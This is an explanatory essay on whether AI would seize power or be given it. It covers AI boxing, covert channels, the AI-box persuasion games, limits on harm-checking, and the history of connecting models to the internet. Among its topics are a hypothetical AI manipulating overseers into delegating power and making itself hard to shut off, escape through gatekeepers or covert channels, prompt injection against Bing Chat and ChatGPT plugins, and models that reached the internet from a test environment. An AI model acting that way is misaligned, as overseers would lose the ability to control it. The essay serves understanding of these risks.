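# Would AI systems take power or be given it? The argument from gradual delegation and the record of internet access

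## Two routes to power, and the idea of keeping AI in a box

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not people, hold decisive power over humanity's future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the fear of losing control over AI to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped found computing. No takeover has happened, and researchers today disagree sharply about whether one could. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, Yann LeCun has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

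If AI systems can gain power at all, they might seize it against the will of the people who hold it, or they might receive it through delegation. In delegation, people choose to give an AI system a task, access or authority, and they may keep doing so until they have little power left. Early writers on AI risk mostly had seizure in mind, and asked whether the makers of a dangerous system could "box" it, meaning keep it shut off from the world. Others answered that the makers would hardly try, because people would voluntarily give AI systems access and authority.

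### Taking power and receiving it

Bales, following earlier writing on takeover, counts as power whatever helps with a great many different aims, such as money, land, factories or useful technology. "Decisive" power over humanity's future sets the bar much higher than that. The condition closest to it in Bales's paper is disenfranchisement, in which AI systems rather than humans play the key role in how civilisation develops. A dictator who rules through an army of machines does not meet this condition, since one human still decides. (Nor does the definition settle whether the outcome is bad. As Bales points out, a cruel dictator losing control of a society is a different matter from a democracy losing it.)

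Bales uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power. The wider usage, which covers any route by which AI systems end up in power, works better for comparing the routes, and "seizure" can describe the narrower set of cases.

The more common term in policy documents is "loss of control", which is broader than takeover. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If a shop's ordering software fails and the shelves go empty, the managers have lost control of their stock, but nothing else has gained it. They also observe that control exists at different levels. Someone can lose control over how a letter is worded but keep control over whom the firm does business with. Much of the argument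 about delegation is about whether losses of control at low levels lead to losses at higher levels.

As Bales presents it, the case for expecting seizure starts from the claim that some future systems will be goal-driven, meaning that they select actions because those actions promote a goal. Money, resources and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal, so a goal-driven system has a reason to acquire them whatever its goal is. This claim is known as the instrumental convergence thesis. If the goal leaves no room for human interests, and the system is capable enough, it takes what it can and resists anyone who tries to stop it. Bales thinks the argument is worth taking seriously but far from decisive, and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. On this account, seizure might succeed partly because people will already have delegated a great deal of power to the systems.

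Delegation can give AI systems power even if they have no ambitious goals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes systems that at first write emails and do administrative chores, later supervise whole departments, and eventually manage supply chains too vast for any person to follow. Nobody seizes power in this scenario. Each gain in efficiency deepens the dependence, until unplugging the systems would cause immense disruption and a government that removed them from its armed forces would be outmatched.

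The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls delegation that goes wrong in this way "passive" loss of control. People hand important decisions to AI systems whose decision-making is too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In "active" loss of control, the systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Researchers had given the largest share of their attention to active loss of control that nobody designed or instructed the system to cause, and they still tend to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews only this kind. It leaves out passive loss of control and what it calls delegated control, where a system acts on what it believes people would approve of without waiting for a command.

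Most delegation is harmless and stops far short of giving AI power over society. In gradual disempowerment, delegation continues until humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaces people in many small steps. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with abrupt takeover. It also differs from a handover, which is a deliberate transfer of final authority over society to AI systems, because a society could slide into gradual disempowerment without noticing.

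In a mixed case, an AI wants power and waits for people to give it some. ("Wants" is shorthand for being goal-driven in the sense above.) Such a system does its work well, breaks no rules and collects permissions as trust in it grows. An onlooker would see ordinary delegation. In a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks imagines a more active version, in which power-seeking agents manipulate their overseers into delegating more freedom to them. The shrewdest would make themselves hard to switch off by becoming embedded in power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives.

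This case has features of both delegation and seizure. The people in charge agreed to the transfer, as in delegation, though their agreement may rest on a false belief about the system. The system's motive is closer to seizure. The difference may not show until someone tries to take the power back. Revocability is the practical ability to do that, not only the legal right, and it matters whatever the system's motives were.

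### Boxes, gaps and channels

Boxing means isolating an AI system so that it can affect the world only through a few watched channels. A channel is any path by which the system's output affects the world, including cables, radio links and people who act on its advice. If a boxed system recommends a dose and a doctor prescribes it, the output affects a patient even without a network connection. The gatekeeper, the person who talks to a boxed AI and decides whether to release it, is also a channel.

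The strictest box has an air gap, meaning that no network connects the computer to the outside world. Security engineers have found the term hard to define. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to a network-security mailing list, Josefowitz (2022) quotes a proposal to add "or wirelessly" to a definition that had mentioned only physical connections. That definition still allows data to cross the gap if someone moves it by hand, for example on a memory stick.

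"Air gap" also has a second sense, which treats people as part of the system. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *logical perimeter* as a boundary that includes every intended user who receives a system's output without reliable human review, and notes that the place where such a review happens is commonly called an "air gap". By this definition, a doctor who follows a machine's advice unchecked is inside the perimeter. Writers on AI usually mean the physical sense.

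A sandbox is a milder measure, a restricted computing environment that limits what a program can access. According to NIST's *Sandbox* entry, a sandboxed program usually cannot reach the file system or the network. But the restrictions are settings on a computer that may itself be online, and its owner can allow an internet connection if the work seems to need one. A sandbox can also have bugs. An air gap fails in fewer ways because the computer lacks the hardware for a connection.

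People usually suggest using a boxed AI system to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* calls this an Oracle AI, one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and finds that even this limited arrangement poses considerable challenges. One difficulty is that answers are valuable because someone will act on them, so the box must keep at least one channel open to be useful.

### Knowing the web and being on it

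A chatbot can discuss web pages without being connected to the internet. Developers collect text with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save copies. During training, a computer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts the saved text well. Someone can then copy the file of trained weights to a machine with no network connection, and the model can still discuss the pages as they were when the crawler saved them.

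Live internet access is the ability to fetch current pages or act on real websites, and it comes from outside the model's weights. Typically, the model still only produces text. A separate program, the scaffold, detects text that requests a search or a page, carries out the request, and adds the result to the model's input. Whoever runs the scaffold chooses which requests it carries out. People therefore decide on live access separately from training, and they can grant or withdraw it without changing the weights.

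Reading a page also differs from acting on a site. Reading leaves the site more or less as it was, while acting means submitting a form, sending a message, changing a record or paying for something, which affects other people. The distinction is not strict, since every request for a page also sends something out, and a web address can be long enough to carry a message to whoever runs the server. Still, a system can do much less this way than with an email account or a bank card.

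An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an account or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). Its operators may build in approval steps, where the agent must wait for a person to review and approve its next action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses the common phrase "human in the loop" for this arrangement.

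### A scale of access

The six positions below range from an AI sealed in a box to one with full authority. The scale was made for this comparison and is not a standard from the literature.

1. Isolated. The system runs, and only the people watching the box see what it produces.
2. Answering people in text. Users ask and the system replies. Whatever happens next, a person does it.
3. Reading live pages. The system can look things up as they are now.
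4. Acting on sites and accounts. It can send, submit, edit and buy, with a person approving each step that matters.
5. Acting without approval. It does the same things and nobody has to say yes first, though somebody may look afterwards.
6. Having the final say. The system's decision stands when people disagree with it, either because a rule makes it stand or because nobody is able to overturn it.

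Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system's access, the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, its authorisations to take specific actions. The early part of the scale mostly concerns access. Later on, the tools can stay the same while people stop checking how the system uses them. Bengio and colleagues also name criticality, the importance of whatever the system is connected to. The scale leaves criticality out, so it does not measure danger. A thermostat that acts without approval is less of a worry than a text-only adviser to a head of state in a crisis. One system can also hold several positions on the scale at once. For example, it may be free to manage the calendar but not the payroll.

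An imaginary AI office assistant shows how a system might gain access step by step. Its developer first tests it in isolation, on a disconnected machine with invented letters. Then a small furniture importer starts using it. The office manager pastes in a customer's complaint, asks for a reply, rewrites half of it and sends it from her own mailbox. The assistant is now answering in text, and its words reach the customer through her.

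The drafts keep using last year's shipping rates, so she switches on web search to let the assistant read live pages. Copying and pasting is tedious, so she gives it a login to the mailbox, and later the company card number. It prepares messages and orders, and she clicks to approve them. At first she reads every one. After some months she approves dozens a day and changes almost none, and the clicking has become the slowest part of the process. She stops requiring approval for routine replies, then for small purchases, then for larger ones. Once a week she reads a summary written by the assistant.

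The firm never formally gives the assistant the final say. But the colleague who used to deal with suppliers has left, and the firm saw no need to replace him. Only the assistant has followed the threads containing two years of terms, exceptions and half-promises. One day the manager objects to a payment, and the assistant explains why it is due. She has no independent way to judge the explanation, so she lets the payment through. She could cancel the subscription to the assistant at any time, but she would then not know which invoices to pay.

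Every step was sensible when she took it, and none required the assistant to have goals of its own. If it had aimed to get the card and the mailbox from the beginning, and been patient, events so far could have looked exactly the same. This is not a takeover, because the owners can still hire someone, get through a bad quarter and recover, and the assistant does not run the courts, banks and competitors outside the office. For delegation to end in takeover, something similar would have to happen in a great many institutions, including the ones that people would normally turn to for help.

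### The two questions

Whether isolation would hold is a separate question from whether anyone would try it. The first depends on the strength of the box, including the gatekeeper's resistance, which the AI-box experiment tested by having a person play the AI and argue for release. The second depends on what developers and their customers stand to gain by connecting a system. If the system is never put in a box, the box's strength hardly matters, so the early debate could be right about every technical point and still have little bearing on what people do.

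Which precautions are worth taking depends on whether AI systems would take power or be given it. Stronger containment, monitoring, and tests for hidden goals make sense against seizure. Most of these would not have helped the furniture importer, where the manager typed in the password herself. A limit on what she could hand over might have helped, as might a second employee who still knew the suppliers. The mixed case calls for both sorts of precaution, and it is hard to plan for because the list of permissions granted would look the same as in an office where nothing was wrong.

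## The debate over whether an isolated AI would stay isolated

Computer scientists were trying to stop untrusted programs from leaking data long before any AI was capable enough to need confining. Their methods deal with most of the channels through which a confined AI could reach the outside world, but not with the answers it gives, and the later debate was mostly about those answers.

### Leaks from an ordinary program

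Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs a program somebody else wrote. If the program calculates taxes, for example, the customer has to give it his income but doesn't want its author to learn the figure. Lampson assumes that the computer can already stop the program from reading files it isn't authorized to read. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing on the data the customer gave it. Unlike a miscalculation, which leaves the customer with wrong results to complain about, a leak usually leaves no sign.

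The program can leak the income in obvious ways, such as writing it into its author's files, sending him a message, or storing the figure until he next uses the program. Less obviously, if the author receives a copy of the bill, the program can hide data in the amount by raising or lowering it by a few cents. It can also signal by opening and closing a file. On some systems, opening a file locks other programs out, so a second program working for the author can keep trying the same file and read "locked" as 1 and "free" as 0. With two more files to signal "sent" and "received", the two programs can pass a stream of digits.

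Even without files, the program can send a message by alternating between heavy calculation and waiting for the disk, while its accomplice watches the computer slow down and speed up. Lampson called such paths covert channels because nobody intended them to carry information. Noise can slow the message but not block it, because a suitable code will get it through as long as the program has any effect on the computer's performance. Even one bit per second comes to 86,400 bits a day, enough for several pages of text.

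The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program, including the operating system. Lampson thought this "quite impractical". He proposed instead that a confined program keep no memory from one use to the next and call only programs that are trusted or themselves confined. He added a principle called masking, in which the customer decides everything that goes into the remaining channels. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the program could only accept or refuse the job. If these measures are too burdensome, the customer can accept a small leak and limit its rate.

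Lampson argued that programmers could write a supervisor (the part of the operating system that controls other programs) that blocks these paths, but he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

A boxed AI may be easier to confine than the tax calculator in one respect, but it is harder in another. Covert channels need an outside accomplice who knows where to look, and a boxed AI may not have one. However, masking fails for the AI's most important channel, its answers, because nobody can calculate beforehand an answer they need the AI to supply, as a customer can with a bill. Even if Lampson's methods blocked every side channel, as they could in principle, the gatekeeper would still be reading text that the AI had chosen.

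### A prisoner who thinks faster

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought an isolated AI could escape through text alone. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge has little doubt that, over some years of his own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. At that ratio, a master who spends one minute reading a message gives the prisoner almost two years to plan the next one.

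The prisoner in Vinge's argument thinks faster than a human but is no smarter. Vinge calls this weak superhumanity, and he expected strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind, to be profoundly different. He doubted, for example, that a dog would reach any human insight in a thousand years of fast thinking. The argument against confinement depends only on the weak kind, so it is hard to dismiss as speculation about godlike machines.

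The argument does assume that the masters take the advice. The prisoner gains time, but he can learn what the lock looks like or who holds the key only through the data link. Masters who asked narrow questions and did little with the answers would be much safer than masters who asked how to run their affairs, but they would also get much less out of their prisoner.

Vinge considered building rules into the machine's mind instead of isolating it. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models.

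In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) took up a related problem posed by the philosopher David Chalmers. The "singularity" is the point at which machines smarter than people drive runaway progress. Chalmers suggested creating the first such machines inside a simulated world with its own physics, where people could watch how they behaved before giving them any access to the real world. Ideally, nothing would leak out of the simulation.

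He saw that complete isolation was impossible, or at least pointless, because anyone who looks at the simulation gets information from it, and that information affects what they do next. The people running it could also let the machines out whenever they chose, and a machine that could talk to them might promise to cure diseases and end poverty. A machine that couldn't talk but had read human texts could still work out a good deal about human psychology, then behave in whatever way would get its observers to release it.

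So people also have to stop information from leaking in. The machines should have no conversations with people, no books, and as few clues as possible that somebody designed their world. Chalmers thought a mind far beyond ours would still find a way out. But he expected the method to work for a while on early systems, and he judged it almost certainly safer than giving them robot bodies. People could slow the simulation down or leave it isolated if the systems turned out badly, and allow limited communication first and bodies later if they turned out well.

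Developers train today's language models on an enormous amount of human writing, which breaks the no-books rule from the outset. The developers therefore lack whatever protection an AI's ignorance of people might have given them.

Yampolskiy was more willing to work with confinement. After reviewing existing solutions and their shortcomings, he proposed a protocol for a more secure environment, which he said "might delay" the harm from a singularity while still allowing people to benefit from superintelligence. Even a delay could be very useful if people used it well. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took a similar approach. They had found the general problem of controlling a superintelligence considerably harder than expected, so their paper *Thinking inside the box* analyses a narrower case, the question-answering Oracle.

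Others doubted that an isolated AI could ever understand its guard. In *RE: AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list about the singularity, Hales (2002) considered whether a mind can work out human behaviour by abstract reasoning alone or has to live in the world it is supposed to understand, much as people learn the piano by playing it, not by correspondence. Hales favoured the second view, and wrote that an AI that understood its guard well enough to argue its way out "would never be in the bottle in the first place".

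Hales's objection is a good one against a machine that starts from nothing. A language model learns in a third way that Hales didn't list, by training on what people have written to and about each other, including quarrels and sales pitches. That may or may not be enough to persuade a particular person to do a particular thing. No machine could be tested on this in 2002, so a person played the machine's part.

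### The AI-box experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, kept meeting people who were sure they could refuse to let an AI out, so he offered to play the AI himself. In each of the first two games, he and a volunteer gatekeeper typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced to a mailing list on 6 July that both gatekeepers had let him out.

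The players in those two games had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky later wrote a fuller protocol for anyone who wanted to try. The gatekeeper must keep talking to the AI player, but can resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI player can lie, manipulate and promise eternal life within the game, but can't make threats or offers outside it, such as offering to pay the gatekeeper $100. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words doesn't count.

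The AI player also decides what is true inside the game. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply "here it is", and the cure then exists in the game. If the gatekeeper tests the cure or inspects the AI's source code, the AI player makes up the findings. A single gatekeeper has sole authority over the release, and he can't consult real friends or insist on a committee.

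Under the protocol, the AI player does not win if the gatekeeper merely accepts a complicated blueprint from the AI, or gives it an "input-only" internet connection that can send arbitrary requests for web pages. Yudkowsky excluded these because he wanted to test persuasion alone, and he gave them as examples of things that a real AI "could obviously use to get loose". Companies have since sold AI products with roughly that kind of internet connection as a standard feature.

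In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky recounts three later games. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. They seemed more curious than convinced that no machine could persuade them, but the money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. He won once and lost twice, then stopped playing because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

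| Game | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (March 2002) | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he stays in the box | Released |
| 2 (July 2002) | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he stays in the box | Released |
| 3 | Carl Shulman | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars for a release | Released |
| 4 | Russell Wallace | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars for a release | Kept in |
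| 5 | D. Alex | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars for a release | Kept in |

Yudkowsky's accounts of the stakes in his early AI-box experiments don't quite agree. Under the terms he published in 2002, only the AI player could lose money, so the gatekeeper stood to gain by holding out. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, accompanies a much later book he wrote with Nate Soares. In a footnote there, he remembers a bet in which the gatekeeper risked $20 for giving in while he risked nothing, and says that the gatekeeper paid. The sums were small either way, but the two arrangements give the gatekeeper different incentives.

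Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports playing one game as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, and replaces several of Yudkowsky's rules that Tuxedage found lacking. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage counted three wins and three losses. One gatekeeper who kept Tuxedage in the box still found the game emotionally wrecking and didn't expect to play the part again. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game from the view of a gatekeeper who let the AI out, under rules close to Yudkowsky's.

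### What a role-play can show

Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky won, because the protocol lets the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) explains that he didn't want everyone reading the transcript and deciding they would not have been convinced. He also didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password".

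Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't check why a gatekeeper gave in. He might have been persuaded by an argument that a real AI could use, for instance that each day of delay means deaths it could prevent. Or he might have been persuaded that a release would make a good story and get people to take the danger seriously, an argument that would work only in a game. The ban on outside inducements arguably rules out the second argument, and nothing suggests that any gatekeeper gave in because of it. A trusted third party could have read the transcripts and reported on this point without publishing them.

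In another message from July 2002, Yudkowsky describes people who say they can't imagine anything an AI could say to make them open the box, and writes that the experiment is meant to show that they are wrong. One release is enough to undermine their certainty. But five games with self-selected players can't show how often gatekeepers in general would give in, and Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

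He won both games with small stakes but only one of the three with large stakes, and some readers concluded that gatekeepers hold firm once they have something to lose. That may be right, but if three wins were distributed at random among five games, both small-stakes games would be wins three times in ten. The later gatekeepers also had different reasons for playing than the earlier ones, so money was not the only difference.

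In some ways the game is easier for the AI player than escaping a real box would be, and in others it is harder. A gatekeeper who agrees to release the AI loses some pride and at most some money, since no real AI escapes, and he has to accept invented evidence. But a real AI could produce a real cure, which is a far better bribe than a pretend one, and it might be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky. So his losses are weak evidence that a real box would hold, and his wins are somewhat better evidence that it might fail.

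A gatekeeper who rarely gives in can still be likely to release the AI over many conversations. If he gives in with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one release in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and a hundred conversations, that is about 63 per cent. If two people had to agree, and persuading one made it no easier to persuade the other, p would fall to 1 in 10,000 and the total to about 1 per cent. The real gain would be smaller because colleagues tend to think alike, but requiring a second person's approval is so easy that its absence from the game matters. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants that others might test.

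Carl Shulman, who let Yudkowsky out in the third game, continued to support boxing. He expected it to work better on modestly superintelligent systems than on stronger ones, and thought it required few enough resources to be worth having in any case. Losing the game had presumably shown him that gatekeepers can be persuaded, but he thought a flawed box could still be useful, especially alongside other safeguards.

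### Alice and the price of a useful box

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the main problem with isolating an AI is that it would make the AI useless, not that the AI might persuade people to release it. They grant that people can contain an AI, for example by burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never going near them. The AI would then be safe, but it could not do what its builders want, such as cure cancer or invent new technology.

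Suppose an AI is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, and people hope to get extraordinary technology from it through her. Alice may be honest and careful and never want to let the AI out. The AI gives her a design for a machine that no human could have invented. She can't fully understand it, so she builds the parts by following instructions whose purpose she has to take on trust. In effect, the AI can still act in the physical world through her.

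Yudkowsky and Soares's point holds even if Alice can't be manipulated, because she means to put the AI's ideas into practice and does only that. People often mistake this point for the claim that a clever AI could manipulate any gatekeeper, which Yudkowsky and Soares also think is probably true. Under the rules of the 2002 game, Alice would have won, since accepting a blueprint didn't count as a release.

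They argue that once the AI can affect the world usefully, "you lose the safety in the process". That seems too strong as a general rule, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose Alice asks only for the prime factors of a very long number, listed from smallest to largest. She can multiply them together, test that each one is prime, and discard the answer if it fails. An answer that passes is correct whatever the AI's motives were.

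This request also meets, or nearly meets, Lampson's masking principle. A number has only one set of prime factors, and Alice has fixed their order, so the AI cannot hide a message in its choice of words. It could still refuse to answer or deliberately answer wrongly. It could also vary its response time, though Alice can deal with that by collecting every reply at the same hour.

A mathematical proof is a little worse. A simple program can check each step, but a theorem usually has many correct proofs, and the AI's choice among them could carry information to someone who knew how to read it. Software is worse than a proof, since it can pass every test Alice thinks of and still contain a flaw. She can't find out what a new drug does over ten years without giving it to people for ten years.

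Alice can therefore choose how much usefulness to give up for safety, but the tradeoff gets worse as her requests become more ambitious. Yudkowsky and Soares are surely right that nobody spends a fortune on a superintelligence to factor numbers. A developer who made only the safest requests would give up most of what made the system worth building.

### The proof from the halting problem

One argument against boxing rests on a mathematical proof that is less conclusive than it first seems. The proof starts from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case.

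His argument is roughly that if somebody had written a perfect halting-checker, somebody else could use it to write a contrary program. This program would read the text of any program, use the checker to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and do the opposite, stopping only if the prediction was "runs forever". If the contrary program were run on its own text, the checker's prediction would be wrong, so the checker could not have been perfect.

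The same impossibility applies to deciding whether a program does harm. A reduction shows this by proving that anyone who could solve the new problem could also solve the old one.

1. Suppose that there is a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. Nobody needs to know whether T stops on I.
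3. Write a new program, Q. It first runs T on I, in a way that can't hurt anyone. If that run ever ends, Q goes on to do something harmful.
4. If T stops, Q reaches the harmful part. If T runs for ever, Q never gets there. So Q does harm exactly when T stops.
5. Give Q to the harm-checker. Its verdict on Q reveals whether T stops on I.

Because T can be any program and I any input, the harm-checker would also be a perfect halting-checker. Turing showed that no perfect halting-checker exists, so a perfect harm-checker can't exist either.

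This applies to AI because a superintelligence should be able to run any program that an ordinary computer can, including Q. A guard that allowed everything harmless and always stepped in before anything harmful would have to identify harm perfectly. Simulating the AI first does not solve this problem, because the simulation might need the state of the whole world as its input, and if the program never stops, the guard could wait forever for a result.

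The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single procedure can judge every possible program correctly. People can still judge many particular programs. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is plainly harmless. The proof also works with "print the letter q" in place of "do something harmful" in step 3. No program can decide in general whether other programs will ever print a q, but this limit doesn't trouble programmers much.

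A guard can also err on the side of safety by approving only programs it can prove harmless. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would refuse many harmless ones. The theorem rules out a guard that makes neither kind of mistake. It doesn't establish how many useful programs a cautious guard would refuse, and for programs as complicated as a modern AI, that might be nearly all of them.

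People can confine a program without predicting what it will do. A computer without a printer can't print the letter q, whatever program it runs. Lampson made much the same point when he wrote that confinement is a constraint people can impose on a running program, not a property of the program itself. The builders of the concrete bunker need to know about concrete and cables, but they don't need to know what the AI is thinking.

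The theorem that the halting problem is undecidable applies to machines with unlimited memory, but real computers are finite. A closed machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, an observer can therefore always find out whether it stops. But 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Predicting a large AI by brute force is hopeless because of the number of possible states, not because of the theorem.

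Whether an AI stays isolated depends on how people built its environment and what they let through. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Lampson had advised designers of such environments to list every channel and block each one, but warned that they would probably have no rigorous way of knowing when the list was complete.

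## How AI systems were given internet access

By July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, companies had spent years connecting AI systems to the internet on purpose. Most of that access was in products, where the system can fetch a page or act on a site when a customer asks. Developers and outside testers also gave models live access while evaluating their capabilities, and some developers let models browse during training.

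The risks differ between these settings. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour nobody intended. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find the limits of its abilities. A product keeps its safeguards, but it may have millions of users, some of whom will try to get around them.

### Watson and Tay

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat the two most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* It had no internet connection while it played, but according to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, it had taken in Wikipedia, encyclopedias, dictionaries, religious texts, novels and plays over several years.

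IBM kept Watson offline to be fair to the other players, so it wasn't an early example of a boxed AI. Nosowitz's *In Warmup Match, Jeopardy All-Stars Defeated By IBM’s Supercomputer Watson* reports IBM's reasoning that Watson shouldn't be connected to the internet because Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter weren't. Watson also had to press a physical button to ring in, for much the same reason.

Five years later Microsoft gave a chatbot called Tay its own public Twitter account. Tay, released on 23 March 2016, chatted in the style of a young American and learned from what people wrote to it. No employee approved its posts. Microsoft had built filters and tested the bot on groups of users, and a sister bot in China, XiaoIce, had talked to millions of people without much trouble. Within hours, Twitter users got Tay to post racist abuse, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took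 it down after about sixteen hours.

Peter Lee, a vice-president in Microsoft's research division, apologised and called the failure to foresee this kind of attack a critical oversight. He wrote that developers have to try AI out with many people, often in public. A few days later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing, and it repeatedly sent its followers the same message until the company shut it off again.

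### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described how OpenAI had taught its language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things.

At each step of browsing, the scaffold gave the model a written summary containing the question, the text at the model's current place on the page and a few other details. The model replied with a single command, for example to search, follow a numbered link, scroll, or quote a passage. The scaffold carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only memory of earlier steps. The scaffold ignored anything that wasn't a valid command. In the tests, browsing stopped after at most 100 actions, and the model then wrote its answer from the passages it had quoted.

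GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so the team recorded about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. The team also collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, and used most of them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would like.

The team used the reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the browsing model attempted questions, the reward model scored the results, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. In rejection sampling, the browsing model's weights stayed the same. It answered each question up to 64 times, and the program kept the highest-scoring answer.

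The best version combined imitation with rejection sampling. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch people who believe common misconceptions, 75 per cent of its answers were true, but only 54 per cent were both true and informative. It did better than plain GPT-3 on both measures. Nakano and colleagues worried that the citations would also make its mistakes more convincing.

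The paper "WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" states that its model had live web access "at both train and inference time" (inference means ordinary use). It warns that if the model could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to support its answer and then cite the article. Even if no human demonstrated this, a model that stumbled on it during reinforcement learning would score highly because its answer would look well sourced, so training would make the behavior more likely.

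OpenAI's researchers thought the risk from WebGPT itself was very low. Its browser could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and the model seemed far too weak to get around those limits.

The limit on links is weaker than it sounds. Following a link sends a GET request, which by convention fetches a page and changes nothing. Many websites break the convention, and opening the wrong link there can log a user out or delete a file. A browser with no login can't do much damage this way, but a clever enough model might find sites where it could. So the safety case depended heavily on GPT-3's weakness, and later models would be stronger. Nakano and colleagues saw this and wrote that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise with their capabilities, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its access.

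They also knew the older debate. The paper cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and thanks Carl Shulman, the gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the third AI-box game, for discussion and comments. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, both known for their work on AI safety, had suggested the project. Some readers were still appalled that OpenAI had connected a model to the internet during training, because they considered keeping an AI offline the most basic precaution. Others answered that some systems must be weak enough to connect safely, and that OpenAI had at least explained why it thought this was one of them.

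### Search, plugins and Auto-GPT in 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, which ran on an early version of GPT-4 and used live search results to answer questions. It could read web content but could not submit or send anything.

Even read-only access to the web affected how Bing Chat behaved. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published the chatbot's confidential instructions. When he later asked it what it knew about him, it found his posts and called him a threat to its security. The model's weights held no record of earlier conversations, but users were publishing theirs, and the search engine could find them. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, because the oddest replies came in long conversations, but it did not change the chatbot's access to web search.

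Security researchers soon showed that Bing Chat would follow instructions hidden in a web page. When the chatbot read their test page, it tried to get personal details out of the user. This attack is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one run of text, and has no dependable way to tell which parts it should obey. Any system that reads the open web for its user is exposed to it.

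OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. One was a web browser restricted to GET requests, so it could look things up but not submit forms. The company said this reduced the safety risks without eliminating them. Another plugin ran code in a sandbox without internet access. Outside companies supplied about a dozen more, including Instacart for groceries and Zapier, which links thousands of other applications.

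When OpenAI announced plugins, it disclosed that its own testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or get around safety restrictions. It released plugins to a small group of users first, then to all paying subscribers in May. That month the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that when plugins were used together, text on a web page could make ChatGPT fetch a user's email through the Zapier plugin, even though each plugin worked as its makers intended.

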